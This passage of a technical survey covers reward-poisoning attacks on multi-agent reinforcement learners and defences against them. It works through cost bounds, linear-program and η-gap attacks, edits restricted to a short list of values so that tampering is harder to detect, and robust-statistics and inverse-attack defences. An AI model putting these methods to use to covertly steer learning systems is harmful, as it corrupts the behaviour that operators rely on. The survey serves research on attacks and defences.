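In a game with several steps, the attacker must change the rewards by at least as much as poisoning the last step alone would require, because no later reward can influence that step's decisions. Earlier steps may need smaller changes, since edits to late rewards can also change early decisions. Wu and colleagues show that this advantage disappears if the data leave transitions so uncertain that every next state might be equally likely after every action. Future rewards then cannot distinguish one action from another, so the total change must be at least the sum of the changes needed to poison each step separately.

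They also prove an upper bound. The attacker can raise every agent's reward to b wherever all the agents play their target actions, so that every next state looks equally good. The attacker can then treat each step as a separate one-step game. The extra cost is at most 2bnHSN, where N is now the largest number of records for any joint action, plus a term proportional to H²ρ that covers the uncertainty accumulated over the steps.

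No feasible attack costs more than 2bnHSNAⁿ, which is the price of moving every stored reward from one limit to the other. Some datasets come close. If every target action earns −b and every other action earns b, with N records of each joint action, the price in a one-step game is at least

N n Aⁿ⁻¹ (2b + 2ρ + ι).

Repeating such a game over H steps and S states, with transitions that don't depend on the actions, multiplies this by HS. The total change an attacker must make to the rewards therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents, ten actions each, b = 1 and one record of each joint action, it is at least 20 billion.

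This gives limited protection, because a dataset with full coverage also grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the same example, it contains 100 billion rewards, so the attacker changes them by about 0.2 on average. With two agents, the changes must total at least 40 across 200 rewards, which is again 0.2 per reward. Adding agents therefore doesn't increase the change needed per reward, but it does make full coverage unrealistic, and without full coverage the attack is no longer guaranteed to succeed.

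### An older idea: promises that nobody collects

Economists and computer scientists had already studied how an outsider can steer a game by changing its payoffs. In *K-Implementation* (2011; journal version 2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz consider an outsider who cannot change the rules, forbid actions or impose fines, but can credibly promise payments that depend on what everyone does. Like the attacker who alters stored data, this outsider assumes only that players avoid dominated actions.

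In their example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. An agent that uses a provider alone earns 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. Sharing a provider halves each agent's payoff. The outsider wants them to use different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. These promises make the fast provider the dominant choice for agent 1 and the slow provider the dominant choice for agent 2. The agents therefore choose different providers, neither condition for payment is met, and the outsider pays nothing.

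In general, the lowest price of making a joint action z the only reasonable choice is

k(z) = Σ over agents i of [i's best payoff against the others' part of z − i's payoff at z].

The price is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone from z, the same gains that the Nash gap measures, so it is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. In the two-action game, the outsider pays nothing for (B,B) and 1.01 each time the agents play (A,B). If the outsider would accept any outcome from a larger set, finding the cheapest way to get one is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

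The outsider has to cover only n gains, while the total change the dataset attacker must make to the rewards may be exponential in n. Both must make the target attractive against every combination of the others' actions. The outsider can do this by promising rewards for combinations that will never occur, so it never pays them. The dataset attacker has to write each false reward into the records, and every edit counts toward the total. It also has to overcome the learners' statistical uncertainty, whereas Monderer and Tennenholtz's players know their payoffs.

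### Zero-sum games: dropping dominance

Making the target an ordinary Nash equilibrium would require fewer edits, since each agent's target action would have to be best only against the other agents' target actions, but the edited game may then have other equilibria. In two-player zero-sum games, however, a strict deterministic equilibrium is always the only equilibrium. Wu and colleagues base their 2024 attack on this fact.

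In a payoff table of player 1's rewards, where player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, a joint action is the unique equilibrium exactly when its entry is strictly the largest in its column and strictly the smallest in its row. In a game with several steps, the table of Q values must have this property in every state and at every step. Wu and colleagues call the collection of all such tables the unique Nash set of the target. Linear inequalities define this set, which makes it suitable for linear programming.

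The attacker also needs a model of the learners, which is the set of games it believes they might solve after seeing the edited data. For learners that estimate payoffs by averaging the data, this set contains a single game. It may contain two for learners that use optimistic and pessimistic estimates. For learners that use a random part of the data, it contains the games that such parts are likely to produce. The attacker encloses the set in a box, with one interval for each entry of the payoff table. A linear program then finds the smallest edit that moves the whole box inside the unique Nash set. The guarantee depends on the model being right, because a learner that solves a game outside the box may behave differently.

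The attack needs records only for the joint actions in the target's row and column, a requirement called unilateral coverage. With ten actions per player, that is 19 of the 100 joint actions. If these records exist, ρ ≤ (b − ι)/(4H) is sufficient for the attack to succeed. The same edit also controls learners that look for coarse correlated equilibria, because in a zero-sum game a policy is the unique coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when it is the unique Nash equilibrium.

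Wu and colleagues first test the attack on rock, paper, scissors. The dataset contains one record of each of the five joint actions in which at least one player chooses rock, and the target is for both players to choose rock. Originally, player 1 receives −1 for playing rock against paper and 1 for playing paper against rock. The attack changes these rewards to 0.01 and −0.01, a total change of 2.02, so that rock narrowly beats paper. A cruder attack that sets the rest of rock's row to 1 and the rest of its column to −1 changes the rewards by a total of 4. The dominance attack cannot be used here because the dataset lacks the other four joint actions.

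If the dataset contained all nine joint actions once, making rock dominant for both players would require changing the rewards by a total of 4.02, counting one reward per record as before. Rock would have to earn more than scissors even against an opponent who plays paper, which takes a change of 2.01 for each player. Without the dominance requirement, the attack in this game needs about half as much change, and the dataset has to cover only five of the nine joint actions.

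The second test uses matching pennies with random rewards. Player 1's reward is uniform between 0 and 1 when the pennies match and between −1 and 0 when they do not. The target is for both players to play heads. The table gives the average cost for different numbers of records of each joint action.

| Attack | 1 record | 10 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nash equilibrium | 1.06 | 9.09 | 99.47 |
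| Crude edit | 2.12 | 16.08 | 250.46 |
| Dominant-strategy equilibrium | 2.06 | 18.31 | 198.38 |

The dominance attack appears to change the rewards twice as much as the Nash attack, and the average rewards suggest that this difference comes from how the changes are counted. With ι = 0.01, the Nash attack has to raise player 1's average reward for heads against tails from −0.5 to 0.51, a change of 1.01 per record. In a zero-sum game, this edit also makes heads dominant for both players. The 2023 dominance attack treats the two players' rewards as separate numbers, so it would count the change once for each player. The comparison in rock, paper, scissors is better evidence of how much less an attack has to change the rewards when it doesn't need to make the target actions dominant.

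The method does not extend easily to general-sum games, where a strict equilibrium, such as (B,B) in the two-action game, may not be the only one.

### Targets that require randomising

In many games, every equilibrium involves players randomising, so players may become suspicious if a poisoned game has a deterministic equilibrium. An attacker might prefer a randomised target, but cannot reliably create one by editing data. Such a target relies on exact ties in expected reward between actions, and if there is any uncertainty about the rewards, some plausible games will not have those ties.

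Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, look for the smallest change to a two-player zero-sum game that makes a given pair of randomised strategies the unique equilibrium, with a value in a chosen range. They assume that the players receive the exact payoff table. The person changing it may be an attacker or a designer who wants a fairer game.

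Uniqueness requires two conditions. First, every action a player uses must earn exactly the value of the game against the other player's strategy, and every unused action must do strictly worse. Second, the payoffs among the used actions must determine the probabilities uniquely, which the paper expresses as the invertibility of a certain matrix. The second condition can hold only if both players use the same number of actions. If player 1 uses k actions, the ties between them give k − 1 equations for player 2's probabilities, which have one fewer free value than the number of actions player 2 uses. The same holds with the roles reversed. For one-step games, using the same number of actions is also sufficient for a target to be possible, provided the chosen range includes a value strictly between −b and b.

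Requiring an invertible matrix makes the optimisation hard, so the algorithm first solves the problem without that condition, which leaves only linear constraints. It then adds to the result a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock, paper, scissors game whose unique equilibrium is the target and whose value is zero. Adding this game preserves the target and makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. As the margins used in the first step shrink, the objective value approaches the lowest possible. For games with several steps, the algorithm applies the same conditions to the Q values in every state.

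Two examples show how small the changes can be. In a simplified version of the finger game Morra, player 1 loses 1/12 per round on average in equilibrium. Changing the payoffs by about a third of a point in total makes the game fair without changing either player's strategy. In a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium uses three actions with probability 1/9 each and two with probability 1/3 each. Changing two payoffs by 2 each makes all five actions equally likely, with half the total change needed to turn the game into a well-known five-action game that has this property.

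Wu and colleagues also consider a designer who pays, in each round, only for the altered rewards that the players collect. If the target is deterministic, the designer can often leave its payoff alone and change only the payoffs of other joint actions. Once the players have learned to play the target, the designer pays nothing more, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's example.

### Rewards from a short list

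All these attacks can set rewards to any value within the limits, which can make the tampering easy to spot. For example, a record of rock, paper, scissors in which rock beats paper by 0.01 is obviously forged. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, restrict the edited payoff table to a fixed list of values, such as −1, 0 and 1, partly because this makes the attack harder to detect.

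The restriction rarely makes an attack impossible. In a two-player zero-sum game, an attacker can make any deterministic target the unique equilibrium if and only if the list has at least three values. The attacker assigns one value to the target's entry, a higher one to the rest of its row, and a lower one to the rest of its column. In a general-sum game with any number of players, two values are enough to make any target a strict dominant-strategy equilibrium. Each player receives the higher value for its target action and the lower value for every other action.

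A short list also makes it easier to compute the attack that changes the rewards least. In the zero-sum case, the algorithm tries each listed value for the target's entry, and each choice determines the best value for every other entry. An entry outside the target's row and column takes the listed value nearest to its original. Entries in the target's column do the same but can use only values below the target's, and entries in its row can use only values above it. The running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the table. The answer is exactly optimal because the gaps between listed values already provide a margin, so the attacker does not have to choose ι. For zero-sum games with several steps, Han and colleagues give only a slower integer program.

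Limiting the attacker to whole numbers can considerably increase the total change in rewards that an attack requires. In one example, the target's entry ties with the other entry in its column, and breaking the tie takes a change of 1 instead of 0.01. In rock, paper, scissors with the values −1, 0 and 1, the target of rock for both players requires a total change of 4 instead of 2.02.

This protection is weaker when a dataset has many records, because learners average the records and the average does not have to be on the list. Suppose the data contain 100 games of rock against paper, all losses for player 1. The attacker can raise the average reward to 0.01 by turning 50 losses into wins and one into a tie. The total change is 101, the same as if the attacker could write any number. Anyone who knows the rules of rock, paper, scissors would notice the false wins, but in a game with random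 outcomes, each edited record could look genuine.

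## Learning an equilibrium from corrupted data

Learners that average the stored rewards and solve the resulting game will learn whatever equilibrium an attacker has written into the dataset. They can defend against this by using robust statistics, which limit how far a small share of false records can move an estimate, regardless of the attacker's goal. Alternatively, they can assume that the attacker made the smallest edit that achieves its goal, and infer the possible true rewards from the edited ones. The main chapters of Wu's dissertation all design attacks or modify games, despite the word "Defense" in its title, and it recommends robust statistics as a direction for others.

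Nika and colleagues apply robust statistics to two-player zero-sum Markov games. Their attacker inspects the whole dataset and replaces a share ε of the records with anything, including false states, actions and next states. The linear-program attacks can change only rewards, but in every record, so neither kind of attacker is simply stronger. The goal is to learn strategies with a small Nash gap in the true game, measured here as the sum of what each player could gain by deviating.

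### Pessimistic minimax value iteration

The defence applies to linear Markov games, in which a known function φ describes each state and joint action by d numbers, called features. Average rewards and next-state probabilities depend linearly on these features, and so does the Q function of any joint policy:

Q_h(s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b) · w_h,

where a and b are the two players' actions and w_h is a list of d unknown weights. The learners therefore have to estimate only d weights per step, even if the game has far too many states to record. An ordinary finite game is a special case with one feature for every combination of state and joint action. With ten states and two actions per player, d is 40.

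Nika and colleagues start from pessimistic minimax value iteration, an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues designed for clean data in 2022. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and keeps two versions of the game, one with low estimates of player 1's rewards and one with high estimates. At each step, it adds the recorded reward to the estimated value of the recorded next state, and fits the weights to these sums by least squares. It then subtracts a bonus term from the low Q values, adds the same term to the high ones, and clips both to the range of possible values. Finally, it computes a Nash equilibrium of each version and passes the two values back to the previous step.

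Player 1 takes its policy from the low version, so it avoids actions whose apparent success depends on a few records. Player 2 takes its policy from the high version, which makes it similarly cautious because player 1's rewards are player 2's losses. If the bonus terms are at least as large as the estimation errors, then in the true game player 1's policy guarantees it at least the low value, and player 2's policy holds player 1 to at most the high value. The true Nash gap is then no larger than the difference between the two values.

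### A robust regression and a larger bonus

Least squares makes the algorithm vulnerable because a single record with an extreme value can change the weights by any amount. Nika and colleagues replace it with robust regression and keep the rest of the algorithm. They use two regression methods. Robust least squares tolerates false states and actions, but it needs data in every feature direction. SCRAM needs less coverage, but its guarantee requires the recorded states and actions to be genuine.

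With SCRAM, the bonus term is

Γ = (√K · E + 2H√d) · ‖φ‖,

where K is the number of episodes and E is a bound on the regression error. The last factor is a weighted length that measures how poorly the data cover the features φ. In a finite game with N records of some state and joint action, it equals 1/√(N + 1).

Collecting more data of the same quality shrinks the part of E that comes from sampling error, but not another part, which is of order Hε. If a joint action accounts for a share p of the data, this second part adds roughly Hε/√p to that action's bonus. With H = 10, ε = 0.1% and p = 1%, that is 0.1.

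### What every learner must lose

Nika and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. For every algorithm, there is a game and an attack that leave it with a Nash gap of at least order Hdε with probability at least 1/4. The attacker in the proof changes only rewards, so the result applies to reward poisoning.

The attack targets the combination of state and joint action with the fewest records. If there are d combinations, this one accounts for at most 1/d of the records, so an attacker who can alter a share ε of the whole dataset can alter a share dε of this combination's records. With d = 40 and ε = 1%, that is 40% of them. The attacker alters these records to shift the combination's average reward by an amount of order dε, so that the data fit two different games equally well, and no joint policy is an equilibrium of both. In the proof, the players never leave the combination's state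 once they reach it, so they repeat the mistake for most of the H steps, which multiplies the loss by H.

### What coverage is worth

The upper bounds depend on what the data cover and on what the attacker may change. Data that cover an equilibrium but not each player's deviations from it are not enough, even when clean, because the learners could not tell whether a deviation would increase a player's return. The weakest coverage assumption in the table is therefore unilateral coverage. The third column shows the part of the gap that comes from corruption, without constants and logarithms. The last column shows how small ε must be for this part to stay below H when H = d = 10. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no gap can exceed H, so a bound above H holds for any policy.

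| Coverage | Attacker may change | Bound on the gap | Informative for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, after the attack | Whole records | H²dε | 1% |
| Unilateral, after the attack | Rewards and next states | H²dε | 1% |
| Unilateral, before the attack | Whole records | H²d^(3/2)√ε | 0.001% |
| The same, with no feature vector near zero | Whole records | H²d³ε | 0.01% |

These rates assume that the coverage constants are of order 1/d. This is the best case for uniform coverage, since the features have length at most 1 and must spread over d directions. Poorer coverage makes the bounds larger.

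Under uniform coverage, robust least squares estimates all the weights to within an error of order Hdε. The error in any Q value is then no larger, so the algorithm needs no bonus term, and the errors add up to H²dε over H steps. The lower bound is only Hdε, so either the algorithm or the lower bound leaves room for improvement by a factor of H.

The second row matters most for reward poisoning. An attacker who edits only rewards leaves the recorded states and actions intact, so the data's coverage does not change. The learners can then use SCRAM, whose bound is still proportional to ε even though the data cover far less of the game.

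The square root in the third row appears when coverage is weak and the attacker can also forge states and actions. With full coverage, robust regression limits the error in the weights to an amount proportional to ε. Without full coverage, the known guarantee limits only the average squared error of the predictions. If the squared error is proportional to ε, the error is proportional to √ε, which is much larger when ε is small (1% when ε is 0.01%).

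In the proof, the extra error comes from the forged records. A forged record's features can point in a direction where few genuine records constrain the weights, so its squared prediction error may be as large as H²d. With εK forged records among K, the average squared error rises by up to εH²d, and taking the square root gives an error of order H√(dε). The forged records may also have replaced the records that covered the equilibrium, so the larger bonus term has to allow for both the added error and the lost coverage.

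In the last row, a different analysis gives a bound that is again proportional to ε, H²d³ε, if no feature vector is much shorter than 1/√d. This bound is smaller than the square-root bound whenever the latter is below H, because d³ε is the square of d^(3/2)√ε. But the part of the gap due to limited data grows from about H²d^(3/2)/√K to H²d³/√K. With H = d = 10, this part falls below H after about 100,000 episodes in the first case and about 100 million in the second.

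The thresholds become very strict in somewhat larger games. A game with ten states, two players with two actions each, and 40 steps has H = d = 40. If the attacker can change only rewards and next states, the bound is informative when fewer than one record in 1,600 is false. If the attacker can forge whole records, the bound with the square root is informative only when fewer than one in about 100 million is forged. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but Nika and colleagues report no experiments that would show this.

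### Why the learners must know ε

The bonus terms contain ε, so the learners need to know ε or an upper bound on it. No algorithm can avoid this requirement when coverage is not uniform. Nika and colleagues show that any algorithm that succeeds on clean data will fail on one of two games, with a gap of at least 1/2 and probability at least 1/4, however small ε is. They derive this from a single-agent result by giving the second player only one action.

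A one-step example shows why. Suppose player 1 chooses between A and B, and player 2 has no choice. In the dataset, 99% of the records are of A, with an average reward of 0.5, and 1% are of B, all with a reward of 1. If the data are clean, B is the better action, and an algorithm that succeeds on clean data must choose it. But an attacker who controls 1% of the records may have raised all of B's rewards from 0 to 1, in which case choosing B loses 0.5. The dataset is the same in both cases, and it contains records of the better action in each. A learner given ε = 1% would ignore B's records, and one given ε = 0 would use them. The example also works with 0.01% in place of 1%.

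Uniform coverage prevents this because B must then make up some minimum share of the records, and an attacker whose ε is below that share could not rewrite them all. Nika and colleagues conclude in one passage that their algorithm for uniform coverage works without knowledge of ε, but write in another that its regression method requires ε, so the practical advantage is unclear.

Learners can always assume a larger ε than the real one, but they then give up good actions that are rare in the data.

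### Learning from human preferences

When the dataset contains people's preferences instead of rewards, the learners must first infer the rewards. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, by the same group and one further co-author, extends the defence to this case and to general-sum games with n agents. Each sample contains two recorded runs and n labels, one per agent, showing which run is better for that agent. The attacker can replace a share ε of the samples, both runs and labels.

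The learners assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first run is

σ(total reward of the first run − total reward of the second), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Because rewards are linear in the features, fitting the weights by maximum likelihood is ordinary logistic regression. To protect the fit from corrupted data, the learners use trimmed maximum likelihood. They first rescale the features and remove samples whose features are outliers. Then they start with all weights at zero, keep the fraction 1 − ε of samples whose labels are most likely under the current weights, and refit the weights to those samples. They repeat these last two steps until the likelihood hardly improves. The trimming tends to remove labels that contradict the rest of the data, while false labels consistent with the rest do little harm.

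Trimming works less well when one run is far better than the other. If their total rewards differ by 10, people prefer the better run 99.995% of the time, and if they differ by 5, 99.3% of the time. An attacker can therefore make a difference of 10 look like one of 5 by flipping fewer than 0.7% of the labels for such pairs. This sensitivity appears in the paper's theorem for uniform coverage as a factor of at least e^H, which is at least 22,000 for H = 10. The paper's summary of its results omits this factor.

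Under uniform coverage, the trimmed estimate has a bounded error, so the learners can compute the highest and lowest plausible reward for every state and joint action. For a given joint policy, they use the high rewards to estimate what each agent could earn by deviating, and the low rewards to estimate what it earns by complying. The sum of these differences over all agents is very likely to be at least the true Nash gap. The learners calculate this sum for every joint policy and choose the policy with the smallest one. Apart from the factor e^H, the corruption adds an amount of order Hn·ε^(1−o(1)) to the gap, which is nearly proportional to ε. The factor n appears because the gap adds up the agents' gains.

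### Planning for the worst plausible rewards

With only unilateral coverage, different weights can explain the labels almost equally well, and the trimmed estimate may be far from the true weights. The learners therefore keep every reward function under which the labels are nearly as likely as under the estimate. They look for the one that makes the gap largest, then for the joint policy with the smallest gap under that reward function.

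Finding the worst rewards is difficult because the gap depends on an equilibrium that the learners do not know. Mandal and colleagues solved a similar single-agent problem in 2025 with a primal-dual method, but the paper's researchers know of no equivalent for Markov games, so they use an approximation. In a linear game, the gap grows fastest in the direction given by the average features of an agent's deviations minus those of the equilibrium. The learners replace this direction with a robust estimate of the difference in average features between the two groups of recorded runs, and take T₁ small steps along it within the set.

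This is a crude substitute. The direction is the same at every step, and it would be zero if the same policy had produced both groups of runs. The paper's argument for it is that all the plausible reward functions lead to similar gaps, so a biased search costs little. The resulting bound on the gap is of order

n · H^(5/2) · d^(3/4) · √ε,

multiplied by constants for coverage, plus terms that shrink with more samples and more search steps. The proofs also use the inverse of σ, whose slope at probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)). The paper establishes only that this slope is finite. It grows exponentially with the difference in total reward, so the bound probably conceals a factor similar to e^H.

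Nika and colleagues had avoided the square root under unilateral coverage by assuming that states and actions were uncorrupted. The preference paper does not assume this, and it leaves open whether any algorithm could improve on √ε in this setting.

### A version that computers can run

Checking every joint policy takes far too long, and computing Nash equilibria of general-sum games is hard even with clean data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* therefore also gives an algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria. It estimates the worst rewards in the same way and then works backwards through the game. At each step, the agents run a no-regret algorithm called Optimistic Hedge against each other for T₂ rounds, and their average play becomes the policy for that step. The bound is the same as before plus a term of order Hn²/T₂, which can be made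 arbitrarily small by running more rounds.

The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows somewhat faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. With two agents and ten features, one term, (nd)^(log(1/ε)), is about a billion at ε = 0.1% and about a million times larger at ε = 0.001%, so cleaner data take longer to process. Learners can shorten the computation by assuming a larger ε, but this weakens the guarantee. The paper contains no experiments and leaves implementing the algorithms to future work.

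All these guarantees bound only the gap, so in general-sum games they do not rule out attacks that leave the true gap at zero, such as the one that moves agents from (A,A) to (B,B) in the two-action game.

### Reasoning back from the attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, take the other approach, for a single learner. Their attacker may change every reward by any amount, so a limit on ε would not help. But the attacker chooses the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that makes its target policy better than every other deterministic policy by a margin ι. The learner sees the altered rewards, knows how actions affect the state, and knows how the attacker chooses the change.

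An attacker that changes rewards no more than necessary leaves every alternative it had to make less attractive exactly ι below the target. Any alternative further below required no change to the rewards. The learner can therefore list the alternatives exactly ι below the target and reverse the attack along the corresponding directions by any amount. This produces the set of all reward functions that an optimal attacker would have turned into the observed ones. The learner can then use a linear program to find the policy with the best worst-case return over this set.

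For example, suppose that action A has a true reward of 1 and action B has a true reward of 0, and that the attacker wants B to appear better by 0.1. The smallest edit lowers A to 0.45 and raises B to 0.55. Because the difference is exactly 0.1, the learner infers that the true rewards may be 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for B, for any x ≥ 0. If it always plays B, its true reward may be arbitrarily low. If it plays each action half the time, x cancels out and its expected reward is 0.5 for every x. An undefended learner would play B and receive 0 instead of 1, so the defence recovers half of the lost reward.

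Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in general, the defended policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the altered ones. It also loses roughly half as much as the target policy when actions barely affect which states come next and the defended policy does nearly as well as the target under the altered rewards. But for some other problems, it can do worse than the target policy by any amount. The defence also loses reward when there was no attack. If the true rewards are 0.45 and 0.55, playing each action half the time earns 0.05 less than always playing the better one.

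The learner does not need to know the margin ι exactly. If it assumes an upper limit at least as large as the real margin, it can calculate the margin from the altered rewards as the target's smallest lead over any alternative. If the assumed limit is too low, the defended policy is the attacker's target. An attacker that knows the limit can therefore defeat the defence by choosing a larger margin, though this requires larger changes to the rewards.

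Unlike the results on corrupted datasets, this result was tested in experiments on small simulated problems. In a navigation task with nine states, the target policy scored −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. In a grid world with 18 states, they scored −1.75 and −0.70. The defence clearly improved on the target policy in both problems whenever the assumed limit was high enough. Random noise in the rewards after the attack made the defence less effective, because the alternatives were no longer at exactly ι. A wider tolerance helped the learner find them again, but without noise it could lower performance by including alternatives that the attacker had not changed.

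### Why several equilibria get in the way

Banihashem and colleagues' learner identifies the attacker's target as the only optimal policy under the altered rewards. Agents in a game could identify the target in the same way only if the altered game had a single equilibrium. Wu and colleagues' attacks guarantee a single equilibrium, which makes them reliable but would also reveal their target. The agents would still have to adapt the backward reasoning, because these attackers minimise the plain sum of changes, and several different edits may achieve the same minimum.

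Deciding what to do with the set of possible true games is harder. In the two-action game, the altered rewards that the agents observe put B ahead of A by exactly 0.01 when the other agent plays A, and by 1 when the other plays B. If the attacker used a margin of 0.01, it may have changed the first comparison but not the second. So (B,B) is an equilibrium of every possible true game and gives each agent a reward of 1. (A,A) gives each agent at least 9.99 in all of these games but is an equilibrium only in some, because if the observed rewards are the true ones, either agent could gain 0.01 by switching to B.

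A single learner would take the higher guaranteed return. Here, agents that insist on an equilibrium they can be sure of will choose (B,B), which is the attacker's target. Agents that want the higher payoff must trust each other to play A, and an agent that plays A alone earns 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player could look for the policy with the highest guaranteed reward over all the opponent's policies and all possible true rewards, without needing to agree on an equilibrium.

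## Changing rewards while the agents are learning

An attacker that changes rewards during live learning has to keep interfering, so its changes add up over the run. But it has an advantage over someone who edits a dataset, because it sees each joint action before choosing the rewards. It can change them only when an agent deviates from the behavior it wants, so it needs to intervene less often as the agents learn to stop deviating.

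### Cost, loss and knowledge

Liu and Lai judge an attack by two totals over K episodes of H steps, or T = KH steps. The attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes to all agents' rewards, plus 1 for every action the attacker overrides. If the attacker has a target policy, the attack loss is the number of times an agent chooses something other than its target action. If the attacker has its own reward function instead, the loss is how far the reward it earned from the agents' behaviour fell short of the maximum possible. An attack is successful if its loss grows more slowly than T, and efficient if its cost does too. Over a long enough run, an attack that is both makes the agents follow the target almost all the time, while the average change per step tends to zero.

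A white-box attacker knows the game's rewards and transitions. A grey-box attacker knows only its target policy, and a black-box attacker knows only its own reward after each step.

An attacker who wants to keep the total change to the rewards small must leave them unchanged, or nearly so, when every agent follows the target. If the attack succeeds, the agents play the target in nearly all T steps, so changing the rewards by a fixed amount in each of those steps would make the total change proportional to T.

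### Penalising every deviation

The η-gap attack is Liu and Lai's white-box method for changing rewards only. Let g be an agent's true average reward in some state when everybody plays the target. If at least one agent deviates at step h, the attacker replaces every agent's reward. An agent that complied receives g, as if the others had complied too. An agent that deviated receives

g − η − (H − h)Δ,

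where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest average rewards in the game. The last term is there because a deviation may lead to better states. If the agent plays its target actions from then on, it receives the g of each state it visits, whatever the others do. Visiting different states can raise that total by at most Δ per remaining step. Every deviation therefore lowers the agent's total reward by at least η, which makes the target a dominant-strategy equilibrium of the altered game. It is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium, provided play under the target can reach every state at every step.

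The bounds follow from the definition of regret. Each off-target choice loses the agent at least η compared with always playing the target, so an agent with regret of at most R(T) can make at most R(T)/η such choices. For n agents,

attack loss ≤ nR(T)/η.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one deviation may lead the attacker to change all n of them, so

attack cost ≤ n²R(T)/η.

Both bounds are proportional to R(T), so a designer who lowers the agents' regret also reduces how much an attacker may have to change the rewards. After a million steps, agents with regret √T can each make at most 1,000/η off-target choices, while agents with regret T^(3/4) can make up to about 32 times as many.

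In games with many steps, R(T) may not be small. Erez and colleagues' best bound on it, for agents that see only the losses along their own path, is of order T^(8/9). With η = 0.05 and constants ignored, the bound on the share of off-target choices is then 20/T^(1/9), which falls below 100% only after about 500 billion episodes. The attack may work much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee that.

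The attack also requires

g ≥ η + (H − h)Δ

in every state and for every agent, because otherwise the penalty would push a reward below 0 and reveal the tampering. At the last step, g only has to be at least η. At the first of 40 steps, it has to be at least η + 39Δ, so the average rewards in the whole game can differ by no more than about 0.026. The proof would still work if Δ covered only the differences in g between states, which is a weaker requirement. Liu and Lai acknowledge that their condition may not hold in practice.

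### The price in the two-action game

The earlier example, in which (A,A) and (B,B) are both equilibria, satisfies the condition once its rewards are divided by 10 to fit between 0 and 1. The target is (B,B), and η is 0.05. The table also includes an attack designed for this game that changes the rewards less.

| Actions of players 1 and 2 | True rewards | η-gap attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
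| A, A | 1, 1 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.949, 0.949 |
| A, B | 0, 0.999 | 0.05, 0.1 | 0, 0.999 |
| B, A | 0.999, 0 | 0.1, 0.05 | 0.999, 0 |
| B, B | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Suppose each player's regret after T steps is at most √T. After a million steps, the two players have made two million choices, of which at most 2 × 1,000/0.05 = 40,000, or 2%, are off target. This share is at most 20% after 10,000 steps and 0.2% after 100 million.

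The general formula limits the total change to the rewards to 80,000. In this game, the η-gap attack changes the rewards by at most 0.95 in total per off-target choice, so the limit falls to 38,000. Most of that change is unnecessary, because the tailored attack only lowers each agent's reward at (A,A) by 0.051, and this already makes B better than A by 0.05 when the other agent plays A and by 0.1 when it plays B. The limit of 40,000 off-target choices still applies, so the tailored attack changes the rewards by at most 0.051 × 40,000 = 2,040.

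A tiny margin is of little use to this attacker. The smallest edit in the dataset example put B ahead by 0.01, or 0.001 on the new scale. At that margin, the regret bound allows two million off-target choices in a million steps, so it does not rule out off-target choices at every step. A larger margin barely increases the total change the tailored attacker makes to rewards, because it changes them more per deviation but for fewer deviations.

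The example matters most for agents that already coordinate on (A,A), but their history slows the attack. If learners rank actions by the total reward each action would have earned so far, action A leads by 1,000 after a million steps at (A,A). Either attack in the table reduces this lead by 0.05 per step, so the agents switch after about 20,000 steps. Learners that give more weight to recent rewards would switch sooner.

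### Targets that already earn the minimum

The η-gap attack cannot make the agents learn (A,B), where player 1 receives a reward of 0. Because 0 is the lowest possible reward, the attacker cannot make B worse than A for player 1 without changing the reward for (A,B).

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) solves this problem for games with one state. A designer, who may be malicious or well-intentioned, can replace the payoff table before every round. The players see only their own payoffs and have regret of order T^α. If every player's target payoff lies strictly inside the permitted range, the designer can use one fixed table that leaves those payoffs unchanged and makes the target dominant, at a cost of order T^α. If a target payoff lies on the boundary, the designer mixes two tables. In one, the target is dominant, and in the other, every entry equals the true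 target payoff. When the regret is of order √T, the weight on the first table shrinks as t^(−1/4), so the designer interferes less over time but never stops completely.

A simpler version for (A,B) shows why this works. At step t, the attacker gives player 1 a reward of t^(−1/4) for A and nothing for B, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 receives 0.999 for B, which is its true reward at the target, and nothing for A.

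- While the players follow the target, the attacker adds t^(−1/4) to player 1's reward at each step. Over T steps this comes to at most (4/3)T^(3/4), or about 42,000 after a million steps.
- Player 1 loses at least T^(−1/4) with every deviation. With regret of at most √T, it can deviate at most T^(3/4) times, or about 32,000. Each deviation by player 1 alone costs the attacker at most 1.

Player 2's deviations add about 2,000, so the total change in rewards is at most about 76,000, and at most 1.6% of choices are off target. The average change per step is 0.076 after a million steps and 0.024 after 100 million. The total change can therefore be kept to order T^(3/4) even when the target already earns the minimum reward. If the margin shrank faster, the attacker would change the target's rewards less but would have to allow more deviations. If it shrank more slowly, the reverse would happen.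 With regret √T, the two parts of the total balance when the margin shrinks as t^(−1/4).

An outsider who could only add payments, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, would have to pay 0.101 at every step to keep the players at (A,B), or 101,000 over a million steps. The attacker changes rewards by less in total over the long run because it can also remove player 1's gain from deviating.

Ma and colleagues tested their designs on four games in which every player used a standard bandit algorithm called EXP3.P. The table gives the share of rounds in which the players played the target, averaged over five trials.

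| Game and target | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, both stay silent | 85% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
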